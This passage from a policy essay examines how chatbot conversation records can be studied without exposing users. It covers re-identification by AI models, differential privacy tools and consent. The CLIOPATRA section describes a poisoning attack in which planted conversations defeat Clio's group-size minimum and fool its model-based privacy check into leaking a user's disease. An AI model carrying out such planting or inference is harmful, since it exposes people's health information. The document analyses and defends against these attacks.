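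Telling a model not to identify anyone makes it name people less often, but it may still work out who they are. In Wen and Li's tests, this instruction reduced the average rate at which attacking models named the right person from 75% to 22%. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, however, it had already found the name during its search. A holder should therefore check the models' working notes as well as their answers.

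It is safer to treat the records in a secure environment as personal data. The holder then has to tell people how it uses their conversations, have a legal basis for that use and protect the text. Outsiders who want to check a finding also have to apply for access. These requirements are a considerable burden, but the holder can correct a mistake by removing a record or excluding a researcher.

### What could be published as anonymous

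Published text has to resist identification by future models as well as current ones. Using web search, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Part of the gap may come from comparing a small model with a larger one, but newer models are clearly getting better at this. The web also keeps growing, so the scientist whose match Li rejected may become identifiable as soon as the paper comes out.

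The EDPB says that data can become personal again when identification becomes likely enough, and that the organisation handling the data is then responsible for what it does with them. That responsibility doesn't help once text has been published, because the publisher can't recall the copies.

Repositories should therefore not publish linked histories of any length as anonymous. The same goes for single conversations about the user's own health, work, relationships or legal problems, even after careful rewriting. Conversations that contain a draft the user might publish are also unsuitable, however impersonal the subject.

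The best candidates for anonymous release are short, isolated exchanges about impersonal matters, such as requests to explain a grammar rule, convert a recipe to metric units or fix a common error in a few lines of code. The publisher should remove user codes, exact times and anything the user pasted in, and a person should read every exchange before release. Some short harmful messages would qualify too, such as a common insult or a one-line request for a weapon recipe. A few thousand of these harmful messages would help researchers compare detectors, though they couldn't show how a crisis develops.

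Even this is hard to do on a large scale. Suppose a publisher tries to identify the writers of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and fails every time. At Lermen and colleagues' prices, the attempt would cost between $3,000 and $12,000, and the publisher could be 95% confident that today's models can identify fewer than about one writer in 1,000. A release of a million conversations by different people could still include almost 1,000 identifiable writers, while the EDPB's test requires the risk to be insignificant for each person. A small collection that people have checked line by line might pass that test. A million conversations cleaned by software should be published, if at all, only if the writers agree and know that someone may one day identify them.

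## Do summaries and statistics protect the people behind them?

A holder that can't publish conversations as anonymous can still publish percentages or descriptions of groups of conversations. These reveal far less than the text does, but a careful reader can sometimes use them to identify a person.

### What a total can give away

Most holders suppress any figure that covers too few people, but Anthropic gives an example of how a reader can recover one. Suppose a holder reports that users showed low frustration in 70% of 100 conversations and medium frustration in 29%, and suppresses the figure for high frustration because it is too small. Every conversation has to fall into one of these three categories, so the reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration.

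The reader learns only that some unnamed person was very frustrated, which harms nobody. Anthropic therefore treats a count recovered by subtraction as a privacy violation only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That rule is sensible for frustration, but the subtraction would matter if the category were "suicidal" and the reader knew whose conversations were in the group. The holder can prevent the subtraction by merging the small category with the next one and reporting 30% as "medium or high".

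Readers can also learn about one person by comparing two reports. Suppose a repository reports in March that 61 donors have written about an eating disorder. One donor withdraws, nothing else changes, and in April the repository reports 60. Anyone who knows who withdrew can now tell that this person wrote about an eating disorder, even though both figures are well above any normal minimum for publishing a count.

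Even a single large figure can expose people if it covers everyone in a group. If all 60 donors recruited through one clinic have written about self-harm, someone who sees that figure and knows a neighbour was among them learns that the neighbour has written about self-harm.

### The threat model and the Imperial College audit

For its 2026 pilot, Anthropic wrote a threat model describing the attackers and harms that the published data should withstand. The attacker is the ICO's "motivated intruder", equipped with the most capable AI models. Anthropic assumes that this person has every published cluster, knows how the tool works and what the researchers asked, and can search the web, social media, public records and WildChat.

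An attack succeeds if it links an identifiable person to something they discussed with Claude, such as a bankruptcy, or reveals a sensitive fact about them, such as an illness. It also succeeds if it reveals something sensitive about the members of one local congregation or a company's unannounced product plans. The attacker doesn't have to narrow the results to one person. Anthropic would worry more about a list of 20 people who might be asking how to end a relationship than about a list of 20 who might like swimming.

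Anthropic gave an earlier version of this document and the pilot's clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and Anthropic offered more credits if needed. The team did not re-identify any users or find any violation of the threat model.

The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description contained phrases specific to that software. The link didn't reveal who had used the software, so Anthropic left the cluster in. Besides raising its minimum group sizes, Anthropic has promised to change how Claude writes descriptions so that they carry over fewer distinctive phrases. It will also try the team's linking method on future releases.

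The result is encouraging because the team had what any outsider would have and probably more skill than most. But the team failed over only two weeks, and a better method might still succeed. The team also started from finished output that Anthropic's staff had already read cluster by cluster, so the audit did not test what happens if an attacker influences the tool's input.

### An attack that plants conversations

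In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested whether an attacker could learn a user's disease from the output of Anthropic's tool, Clio, by planting conversations in its input. They used a local copy of Clio that they built, not Anthropic's live system. They gave it 1,000 WildChat conversations and one invented medical conversation, in which a user described symptoms and a disease. The attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations before reading the output. The researchers repeated this for 100 invented users.

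The attack worked best when Qwen models ran the tool, naming a disease for 65 of the 100 users and getting 64 right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the tool's instructions, the attack named a disease for 17 users and was right every time. A model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22 users, but an attacker would not have known which 22.

The minimum group size gave little protection because planted conversations count towards it. If the minimum is 50, an attacker can plant 49 and needs only the target's conversation to reach it.

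The tool's last automatic safeguard, a model's check of each description, also failed. In a later test, the model flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them its top mark for privacy. Its reasons included that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common details, although these details and the symptoms together pointed to one person.

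The attack succeeds less often as the dataset grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease for 26% of users when the tool analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Even at 100,000, every disease it named was correct.

When the researchers told Anthropic, the company acknowledged the general risk and commented on the attack's feasibility. In its threat model, Anthropic explains that it publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the sample dates or the research questions. Those conversations would then have to be picked in random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, end up in the same cluster and get past human reviewers. Anthropic considers this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

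Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz reply that outside researchers, and people they know, can now learn a study's design in advance. They add that Anthropic's protection depends mainly on how hard it is to plant huge numbers of conversations. They cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this.

Anthropic has the better argument about the pilot it actually ran. If the pilot sampled, say, one conversation in 400, an attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. A small repository would be easier to attack because it might analyse every donor's history in every study. An attacker could then sign up 49 fake donors and collect the fee for each.

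### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy protects people even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It is a property of the method that produces the results. Take a dataset *D* and a second dataset *D*′ that is identical except that it has one record more or less. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

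Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ, which is often one in a million. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the data. If δ is zero, results published with ε = 0.1 can make the intruder at most 52% sure that it is. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 5 it is 99%. These limits hold whatever else the intruder knows and however they analyse the results.

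To protect a count, the holder adds random noise, usually from the Laplace distribution, which makes small errors more likely than large ones. The scale of the noise, roughly the average size of the error, is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε. If ε = 1 and each person contributes one conversation, the scale is 1, and the published count is within 3 of the true one about 95% of the time. If each person may contribute 40 conversations, the scale is 40 and the 95% margin is 120.

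Adding noise of scale 1 to each count would make it much harder to tell that the donor had withdrawn. The repository might publish 62 in March and 61 in April, or 60 and then 63. This small amount is enough because the repository counts donors, and one donor changes the count by at most one, however much they have written. If it counted conversations about eating disorders instead, it would need far more noise to protect the same person.

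An intruder can combine several studies of the same people, so the privacy loss accumulates. In the simplest accounting, the total loss is the sum of the studies' ε values. Twenty studies with ε = 1 each have a total of 20, and *e*²⁰ is about 485 million, so the guarantee is practically meaningless. Keeping the total at 1 would limit each study to ε = 0.05 and make the noise 20 times larger. The table shows the resulting 95% margins of error.

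| Most conversations one person can add to the count | One study with ε = 1 | Each of 20 studies sharing a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 | ±60 |
| 40 | ±120 | ±2,400 |

Suppose a harm has affected 30 of a repository's 30,000 donors. A single study could publish that count to within 3. If 20 studies shared the privacy budget, each would have a margin of error of 60, twice the count.

Privacy loss doesn't add up across studies of different people, because each person's data go into only one study. A company with a billion users can draw new people for every study, while a repository must keep reusing the same donors' data. This makes differential privacy hardest to use for the small independent holders who might want it most.

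### How Google's Urania works

Adding noise to a number is easy, but nobody knows how to add a measured amount of noise to a sentence. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, found a way round it. Their tool, developed at Google, adds noise to numbers and lets a model write only from what is left:

1. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation and software turns the summary into a list of numbers.
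2. A private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters, using enough noise that no single conversation has much influence on them. The software then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small.
4. A model reads the summaries of some conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
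5. A model writes a title and description for each cluster from those keywords alone.

The last model never receives any conversations, so a planted conversation can't make it repeat what somebody else wrote. The list of 200 keywords also has to be safe, so the holder either selects it with differential privacy or draws it from public data.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared the results with a simplified Clio's. At the loosest privacy setting, with a total ε of about 17, Urania produced around 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the simplified Clio's topics. At the strictest setting, with a total ε of about 5, it produced 300 clusters and covered 8%. Even a total ε of 5 is a weak guarantee, because the intruder in the coin-toss example could become 99% sure.

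Urania's descriptions could also be vague. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model that judged pairs of summaries preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But when it scored the summaries separately, both tools averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference doesn't mean much.

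For the privacy test, the researchers invented only 100 conversations, one of them sensitive. They ran each tool 200 times, leaving out the sensitive one in half the runs, and tried to tell from the output whether it had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. Their method barely worked on either tool, so the test is little evidence of what a determined attacker could learn.

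Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz also tried their stronger attack on Urania. With ε = 25, the attacker was right 15% to 51% of the time when naming a disease, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With ε = 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time. Kairouz works at Google and helped design Urania, so the comparison is not neutral, though it shows Urania failing as well. Both values of ε are much larger than holders normally use. An organisation that advertises differential privacy without publishing ε therefore promises very little.

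Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who has written about the same illness in 40 conversations gets much weaker protection than someone who mentioned it once.

### Image requests and two newer tools

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, published in November 2026, Google researchers Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues used Urania to analyse 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had asked for images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters without looking at any of the images or prompts.

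The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation. Someone with 40 conversations in the study would have a total of at most 1.6, which is still stricter than anything in Urania's original test. Random selection helps because an intruder can't be sure that any given conversation was in the sample.

Despite the tight budget, some clusters are very specific. One contains requests for pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. The detail probably survived because Google had so many conversations to draw on.

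The study is less useful as a model for safety research. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the labels by reading conversations, so they treat the results as evidence of directions and rankings more than of exact figures. They also could not see whether a user came back. Their five categories cover viral trends, marketing, education, product pictures and architecture, and none covers harmful requests such as fake nude images. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, so the results leave out any use that made up less than about one in 42,000 conversations.

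Two other Google tools from 2026 address some of Urania's weaknesses. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the clustering step, which had caused much of the loss at strict settings. A model suggests keywords for each text, software keeps those whose noisy counts pass a threshold, and another model turns them into topics. The tool then repeats the process within each topic, and the privacy budgets for the levels add up.

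With a tight privacy budget, Calliope finds fewer keywords and produces broader topics, whereas Urania's clusters become partly random. If no keyword passes the threshold, Calliope's model proposes topics from general knowledge, and a researcher could mistake them for findings. Cohen and colleagues tested Calliope on texts such as banking queries, film reviews and news articles, so it is unclear how well it handles long chats. Their largest dataset cost about $175 to process with Calliope, compared with $40 with Urania.

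The other tool, described in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), gets more answers from a limited privacy budget. It starts with the questions analysts want to answer. A model works out which features of a conversation matter for those questions, such as the topic and the kind of reply, and sorts each conversation into categories. The software then generates a table of artificial conversations with roughly the same patterns as the real ones. Once the holder publishes the table, anyone can query it as often as they like without using more of the budget.

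On WildChat with ε = 1, answers based on SHIP's table were right 63% of the time, compared with 6% for answers based on Urania's output. The test favoured SHIP because it is designed for known questions and its categories have the same three levels as the answer key. SHIP's table recorded too many short sequences of topics within a conversation and missed the long ones, which seriously limits its use for studying how a conversation turned from homework to suicide.

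### What happens to rare harms

The noise matters most when researchers are looking for a harm that nobody has described. Urania can build its keyword list with a standard rule that keeps only words used in enough conversations. With five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, a word must appear in about 66 conversations to have an even chance of being kept. If the rule had to protect people with 40 conversations each, about 2,600 people would need to use the word. The holder can lower that number to 66 by using only five keywords per person, but would then ignore most of what each person wrote.

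Counting a known harm is much easier. Suppose a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 1,000 of ten million conversations. A margin of 3, or even 120, would hardly change anyone's conclusion, and the labelling model's mistakes would probably be a bigger problem. For fixed questions put to a company's full records, then, a formal guarantee reduces accuracy very little, and I expect there are few good reasons to refuse one.

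Layered safeguards like Anthropic's, by contrast, can keep a cluster of 50 conversations about an unfamiliar kind of harm, with a description clear enough for researchers to follow up, but they don't guarantee protection against a new attack. Because researchers looking for unknown harms need that detail, the holder could give detailed descriptions to approved researchers under contract and publish only the fixed counts, with a formal guarantee.

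### Budgets, group sizes and audits

A holder should set one privacy budget for each person, covering everything it publishes about them for as long as it keeps their records. It should also publish a running account of how much of the budget each release has used. A separate budget for each conversation would be less strict than it looks, because it would give the least protection to the heaviest users, who may include the people in most trouble.

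A repository with 30,000 donors doesn't have a large enough privacy budget to add noise to every table in every paper. It should use the budget on releases where strangers choose the questions or where it publishes the same figures repeatedly, because those are the easiest to compare and subtract. An artificial table like SHIP's would also be a good use of the budget. For individual papers, the repository would have to rely on minimum group sizes and staff checks, and it should tell donors that these carry no mathematical guarantee. Once the budget runs out, the repository has to wait for new donors before it can release new public statistics.

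Companies set very different minimums for the number of users behind a summary or statistic. Google's ATLAS requires ten users per cluster, while OpenAI publishes only figures that cover at least 100 users, according to *CLIOPATRA*. A holder should count people instead of conversations, since one person could account for all the conversations in a group of 50. Sensitive topics such as suicide need a higher minimum than spreadsheets do, and therefore a larger sample.

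The minimum must also apply where two categories overlap, and staff should check whether a reader could work out a small number by subtraction. Publishing from a fixed version of the data once or twice a year, instead of after every withdrawal, would make it harder to infer what one donor had written. A repository could also make planting harder by verifying donors' identities and excluding very new accounts from the count.

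Auditors should have more power than the attackers a holder expects. They should know a study's design in advance, plant conversations and compare the output with earlier releases. They should repeat the tests whenever the holder changes the model, because a safeguard that relies on one model behaving cautiously may not work with the next. Where a holder claims differential privacy, auditors should also check the software and the calculations. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working systems.

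Auditors could test this without putting real users at risk if Anthropic let them plant invented conversations in its practice runs on WildChat and published how many got through the privacy safeguards.

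## Is the consent of the person typing enough?

A holder needs some right to keep users' conversations, even if the figures it publishes from them expose nobody. The usual justification is user consent, but "consent" can mean anything from a signed study form to a setting the user never noticed, and users can't consent on behalf of everyone they write about.

### Five things called consent

| Form | What the person learns | What the person can refuse |
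|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms of service | That the company may use the data in many ways, described in long documents | Only the whole product |
| Leaving a training setting on | That chats may improve the company's models, if the person finds the setting | Training, usually without losing the chatbot |
| Clicking through a notice before a free chatbot | That researchers will collect the chats and may publish them | The free chatbot |
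| Making a share link | That anyone with the link can read the chat | Making the link, but rarely what strangers do with it |
| Signing a study form | Who will read the records, why and for how long | The study, and often particular conversations |

Terms of service and training settings cover almost everyone who uses a chatbot, but people learn the least from them. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Companies often put important details in help pages instead of the main privacy policy. OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents.

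All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out in September 2025. The companies usually didn't train on business customers' chats unless the customer opted in. The training setting can also affect how long a company keeps the text. Anthropic's limit was 30 days for people who refused training and five years for everyone else.

Few people change a default, and some don't know they can. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 chatbot users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, and most had no idea they could opt out of training. Others know and have given up. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) studied 30,240 Reddit posts about privacy and security and found that some users saw data sharing as unavoidable. If people like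 these leave a setting on, a researcher can't tell from it whether they approve.

Companies choose whose chats to study based on whether users allow their chats to be used for training, as OpenAI did for its replay study and Anthropic did for METR's sample. Leaving out people who refused training is a sensible minimum. But people who left the training setting on agreed, at most, to help a company improve its product, so an independent repository would need separate permission from them.

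WildChat's notice was much clearer, since its second screen was only about publication. But anyone who refused lost free access to GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI charged $20 a month for GPT-4 in ChatGPT, so people who couldn't afford that had the most reason to click "OK". A study form avoids this pressure because someone who refuses to sign can keep using the same chatbot.

### What ChatGPT users consider acceptable

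The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why one permission doesn't cover every later use. It holds that people lose privacy only when information moves in a way that breaks the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but sending the same results to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine, even though the patient freely told the doctor about the illness.

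Under the theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. The terms, called the transmission principle, might be that the patient consented or that the recipient must keep the information secret. Chatbots are hard to judge this way because chatbot use has few settled norms. Someone who uses ChatGPT like a search engine would expect different things to happen to their words than someone who uses it like a therapist.

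Tran and colleagues tested these ideas on 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which a user's ChatGPT conversations were shared. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user knew. For example, a university researcher might use the conversations to study AI's risks to society, or an insurance company might use them to personalise advertising. People rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100.

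In answer to a separate question, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than said the same of emails. Scenarios scored an average of 37.6 for appropriateness. Scores fell by 4.2 points if nobody had told the user about the data collection, by 2.0 if personal details stayed in the text and by 1.4 if the conversations were not anonymised. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference.

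These effects are small. A scenario in which a hospital used the chats to improve people's experience with AI, with every safeguard in place, scored about 41. Removing all the safeguards would lower that to about 34. On average, people disapproved either way. Being a university or charity did not raise an organization's score.

Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance matters most to people, but their figures show no detectable difference between users who were asked and users who were only informed. The wording may partly explain this. The scenarios described someone asking for consent but never the user agreeing, so respondents could have pictured themselves refusing. They may also have skimmed after reading 30 nearly identical paragraphs. The survey is good evidence that secrecy makes people more uneasy, but it can't show how many would agree if a repository were properly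 explained to them. Real donation studies are a better guide to that, and they have found hundreds of willing people at a time.

### Is a public link permission for research?

In the summer of 2025, people found that they could search Google for other people's ChatGPT conversations. A user who made a share link saw an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note about web searches underneath. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal. A researcher later collected nearly 100,000, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*.

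OpenAI at first called the checkbox label "sufficiently clear", but then removed the option because people were sharing things by accident (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) explains why a user might tick the box without understanding it. The user had to know that a link can be unguessable and still open to anyone who has it, and that "web searches" meant other people's searches. Hardly anyone sharing a chat with a friend would want it on Google, so users might reasonably have assumed that the box meant something else.

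The same thing happened to Claude users in July 2026. Some of the chats reportedly contained cryptocurrency keys, names and addresses (Nolan, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, 2026). Anthropic replied that nobody can guess the links, and that people who share a conversation make it public. It added that search engines find a chat only after someone posts its link where the search engines can see it (Axios, *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). But TechSpot notes that Claude's notice mentioned "anyone with the link" and gave no clear warning about search engines.

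Researchers have a reasonable argument for collecting share links. The user chose to make the link, nobody broke into anything, and academics routinely study public posts. An ethics board approved ShareChat, and US rules exempt much research on publicly available information. A researcher who copies an exposed chat didn't cause the exposure.

Yan and colleagues prefer share links partly because people behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. Conversations are more natural when users don't expect an audience, but that also weakens the claim that those users agreed to be studied. The researchers found their links through the Internet Archive, whose copies don't depend on whether a user ticked OpenAI's box to let the chat appear in search results. A link sent to one friend could have ended up in the archive because the friend posted it online.

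EU law makes a similar distinction. It gives health information special protection unless the person has "manifestly" made it public. Someone who posts a link on an open forum to their own chat about depression probably meets that test, but someone who emails the link to a cousin doesn't. *sharetrawl* records where it found many of its links, so a researcher could keep only chats whose writers seem to have posted the link themselves.

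Researchers disagree about whether ShareGPT's users consented to having their conversations collected. ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a link, and its service also let anyone request lists of the newest or most viewed conversations. Somebody used that feature to copy tens of thousands of conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) treats the extension's users as having willingly consented to collection. Zhang and colleagues call the same collection a "data leak" and justify studying it roughly as security researchers justify studying stolen passwords. They avoided quoting it word for word.

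Tran and colleagues attribute ShareGPT's withdrawal to the personal details in the text, but the reason is uncertain. According to ShareGPT's developer instructions, copied by Ecosyste.ms, the list feature was switched off "due to excess traffic". Both explanations could be true, since the first is about the dataset and the second is about the feature people used to copy it.

Withdrawal did not remove the copies. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* still offers about 90,000 of the conversations and credits the collection to an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. It predicts "little or no personal information" because ChatGPT warns people not to enter any. Zhang and colleagues found personal information in 106 of the 200 ShareGPT conversations they read, though they had deliberately picked more conversations that were likely to contain it.

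### A sister's illness and an employer's email

Suppose a man called Tom tells ChatGPT that his younger sister Leah, a primary school teacher in a small town, has bipolar disorder and has stopped taking her medication. He wants to visit her, but his manager has refused him time off, so he pastes in the manager's email. In it, the manager explains that two named colleagues are about to lose their jobs and the firm is trying to win a contract from a named client. ChatGPT suggests how to talk to Leah and drafts a reply to the manager. A year later, Tom donates his chat history to a repository.

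Tom can agree to let researchers read about his own worries. He can't give Leah's consent, or that of anyone in the email.

| Whose interest | What is at stake | What the repository could do |
|---|---|---|
| Leah | Her diagnosis, her job and her relationship with Tom | Change "sister" to "relative", and remove her job and town from both sides of the chat |
| The manager | Words written for one employee | Replace the email with a short description, such as "manager refuses leave" |
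| The two colleagues | News about their jobs that they may not have heard | Delete it, since hardly any safety question needs it |
| The employer and its client | Business secrets, and Tom's duty to keep them | Delete the names and terms, and warn donors about work documents before they upload |

Conversations like Tom's are common. Zhang and colleagues often found other people's details in chats about friends, colleagues and clients, one of which included a whole email exchange about a housing complaint. Software that removes all names helps, but a reader who identifies Tom can still identify Leah if he has only one sister. The repository therefore has to hide Tom's identity well to protect Leah. It also has to remove her details from ChatGPT's replies, which may repeat her diagnosis.

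If Tom had uploaded the email as a file, the file name could also have exposed personal information. In May 2026 Hugging Face took a dataset of student debate material offline for about two months over personal information. *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024) explains in an appendix added later that the dataset's creators had cut debaters' names to two letters but left their full surnames in the file names.

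The repository could ask Leah for permission, but this would reveal that Tom had discussed her illness with a chatbot and then given the chat to strangers. A rule requiring consent from everyone mentioned would be worse, because a woman who asks for help with a violent husband would need his permission to donate her own account of what he did. Researchers who interview people about their families face the same problem, and they don't normally ask every relative for consent.

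Under research ethics rules, though, a participant's relative can also count as a research subject. In the late 1990s, researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University sent a young woman a questionnaire that included a question about whether her father had suffered from depression. Her father read it and complained, and federal officials faulted the university for not considering whether he was a research subject too. An ethics board that decides a relative is a subject can still waive the relative's consent if the risk is low enough.

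EU law leads to a similar result. Tom's chat is a private matter while he keeps it to himself, but a repository that stores Leah's diagnosis needs its own legal ground, and Tom's consent doesn't provide one. So even a repository that accepts only donated chats would rely partly on the rules for research without consent.

### Children, people in crisis, the dead and the paid

**Children** are the group researchers most need for studies of cases like Adam Raine's, and the hardest to recruit. King and colleagues report that in May 2025, Anthropic accepted no one under 18, Microsoft didn't train on the chats of users it knew to be minors, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 without saying whether they treated teenagers' chats differently, so King and colleagues infer that both probably trained on those chats.

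Studies of children usually need a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts won't ask a parent to sign a form about them. US rules let an ethics board waive parental permission when requiring it wouldn't protect the child, as with abused children, if another safeguard replaces it. The safeguard might be an independent adviser who meets the teenager alone. The board would still need to consider who steps in if a recent chat shows that the teenager is in danger.

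A simpler approach is to ask young adults for their old chats. An 18-year-old in December 2026 was 13 or 14 when ChatGPT came out, and can legally donate all their chats since then. This would give researchers years of teenagers' chats without recruiting minors. It would miss teenagers who died and would always under-represent the newest products.

**People in crisis** may agree to a donation that they would refuse a month later. Someone with delusions might donate a chat log because the chatbot has convinced them that it contains a great discovery. The repository shouldn't recruit people while they are acutely ill. It could also leave a new donation unread for a few weeks, then ask the donor again for consent. The participants Moore and colleagues recruited had already come to see their experience as harmful, so they were better able to decide. But if a repository accepts only people who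 have recovered, it will understate how badly these conversations can end.

**People who have died** have little legal protection for their chats. US research rules define a human subject as a living person, and the GDPR doesn't cover the dead, although individual EU countries can add their own rules. Relatives often have good reasons to share the records, as the Raine family did, but they may also be the people the user complained about in the chats. A repository should ask every donor at the start whether to delete the records after the donor's death, keep them or let a named person choose. If someone died without donating, an ethics committee should check that a relative's wishes don't conflict with anything the person wrote about who should see the chats.

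**People paid to contribute** can still consent freely, and it would be unfair to expect them to spend an hour on a study for nothing. The usual worry is that people will take risks for money that they would otherwise refuse. The $12 maximum in *Bowling with ChatGPT* is unlikely to have that effect on most Americans or Germans, but it is worth more to a crowd worker in a poorer country. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* recruited donors in four such countries through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks.

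A bigger reward may not persuade many more people to share their conversations. When Tran and colleagues asked about giving chatbots access to people's chat histories, willingness averaged 63 out of 100 in return for more personalised answers and 61 in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. For access to email, both averages were below 25. These were hypothetical offers from chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how someone short of money would respond to a researcher. A repository should pay people for their time, at the same rate whether they share 100 conversations or 1,000, and let them keep the money if they withdraw.

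### Taking a conversation back

Consent forms usually promise that participants can withdraw at any time. How much that promise is worth depends on where the conversation has gone.

| Where the conversation is | What withdrawal can achieve |
|---|---|
| A secure store | The holder deletes the text and the labels attached to it, and destroys the donor's encryption key so that backups become unreadable |
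| A downloaded copy | The holder can demand deletion under a contract, but usually can't check |
| A published table | The old figure stays, since a corrected one could expose the donor, who drops out of the next edition |
| A trained model | The holder can retrain the model without the donor's text or stop using it |

Published datasets come closest to allowing real withdrawal when someone maintains them. *sharetrawl* accepts removal requests from people who appear in a conversation and from those who hold rights in one. But they have to post the share link in a discussion on the dataset's page, which may draw attention to the chat they want to hide. Leah couldn't make a request anyway, because she doesn't know the chat exists. Public AI removes withdrawn chats from its main dataset and tries to notify people who have reused them, but closing an account doesn't unpublish anything.

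Changing a privacy setting may not withdraw a conversation that a user has already shared. OpenAI's *ChatGPT shared links FAQ* explains that existing links remain when a user turns off chat history and training, so the user has to delete them separately. Deleting a link doesn't remove a copy from the Internet Archive, where a researcher found more than 130,000 shared chats from several companies' chatbots, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. The director of the archive's Wayback Machine, quoted in the AI Incident Database, said that the archive would probably exclude all ChatGPT links if OpenAI asked, but that OpenAI hadn't asked.

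Trained models are hard to correct, because nobody can easily find and delete what one conversation contributed. They can also repeat passages from their training data. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete algorithms built on improperly used personal data, but deleting a model because one donor changed their mind would be drastic. A repository should instead keep any model trained on its records inside the secure environment and retrain it on a fixed schedule without the records of people who have withdrawn. The consent form should state the date after which withdrawal can't undo a finished study.

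### Asking once, asking each time or not asking

UK Biobank's volunteers gave broad consent, which means they agreed once to a wide range of health research and let the charity choose the projects. This makes a long-term repository practical, because researchers can study questions that nobody had thought of when people signed up. But a donor who agreed in 2026 to research on self-harm can't foresee what someone might infer from the same text using a 2032 model.

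The alternative is to ask donors again for each study. This gives them more control, but many will stop answering. Only about 55% of the earlier donors on Prolific gave their histories again when researchers invited them back. If donors dropped out at that rate each time they were asked, a repository with 30,000 donors would have about 5,000 left after three requests. Clicking "yes" is easier than exporting a history, so the real losses might be smaller. People who are ill or busy are less likely to reply, though, so the losses would still be uneven.

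A repository could combine the two by asking donors once to consent to a short list of purposes, such as measuring how chatbots respond to self-harm. It would then tell them about each new study and give them a month to opt out. This treats silence as agreement, much like a company's training setting, but these donors have already signed a form and know that the repository exists. Any use outside the list, such as linking chats to medical records or training a commercial model, should need a new signature.

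The law also allows some research without consent. Under the GDPR, a university can rely on a task in the public interest or on legitimate interests, meaning a need that people's rights don't outweigh. For health information it also needs an exception, such as an EU or national law that permits the research with safeguards. The holder may be exempt from notifying someone like Leah individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must still protect her, such as by publishing a general notice. In the United States, an ethics board can waive consent if the study carries minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done otherwise and wouldn't harm people's rights or welfare.

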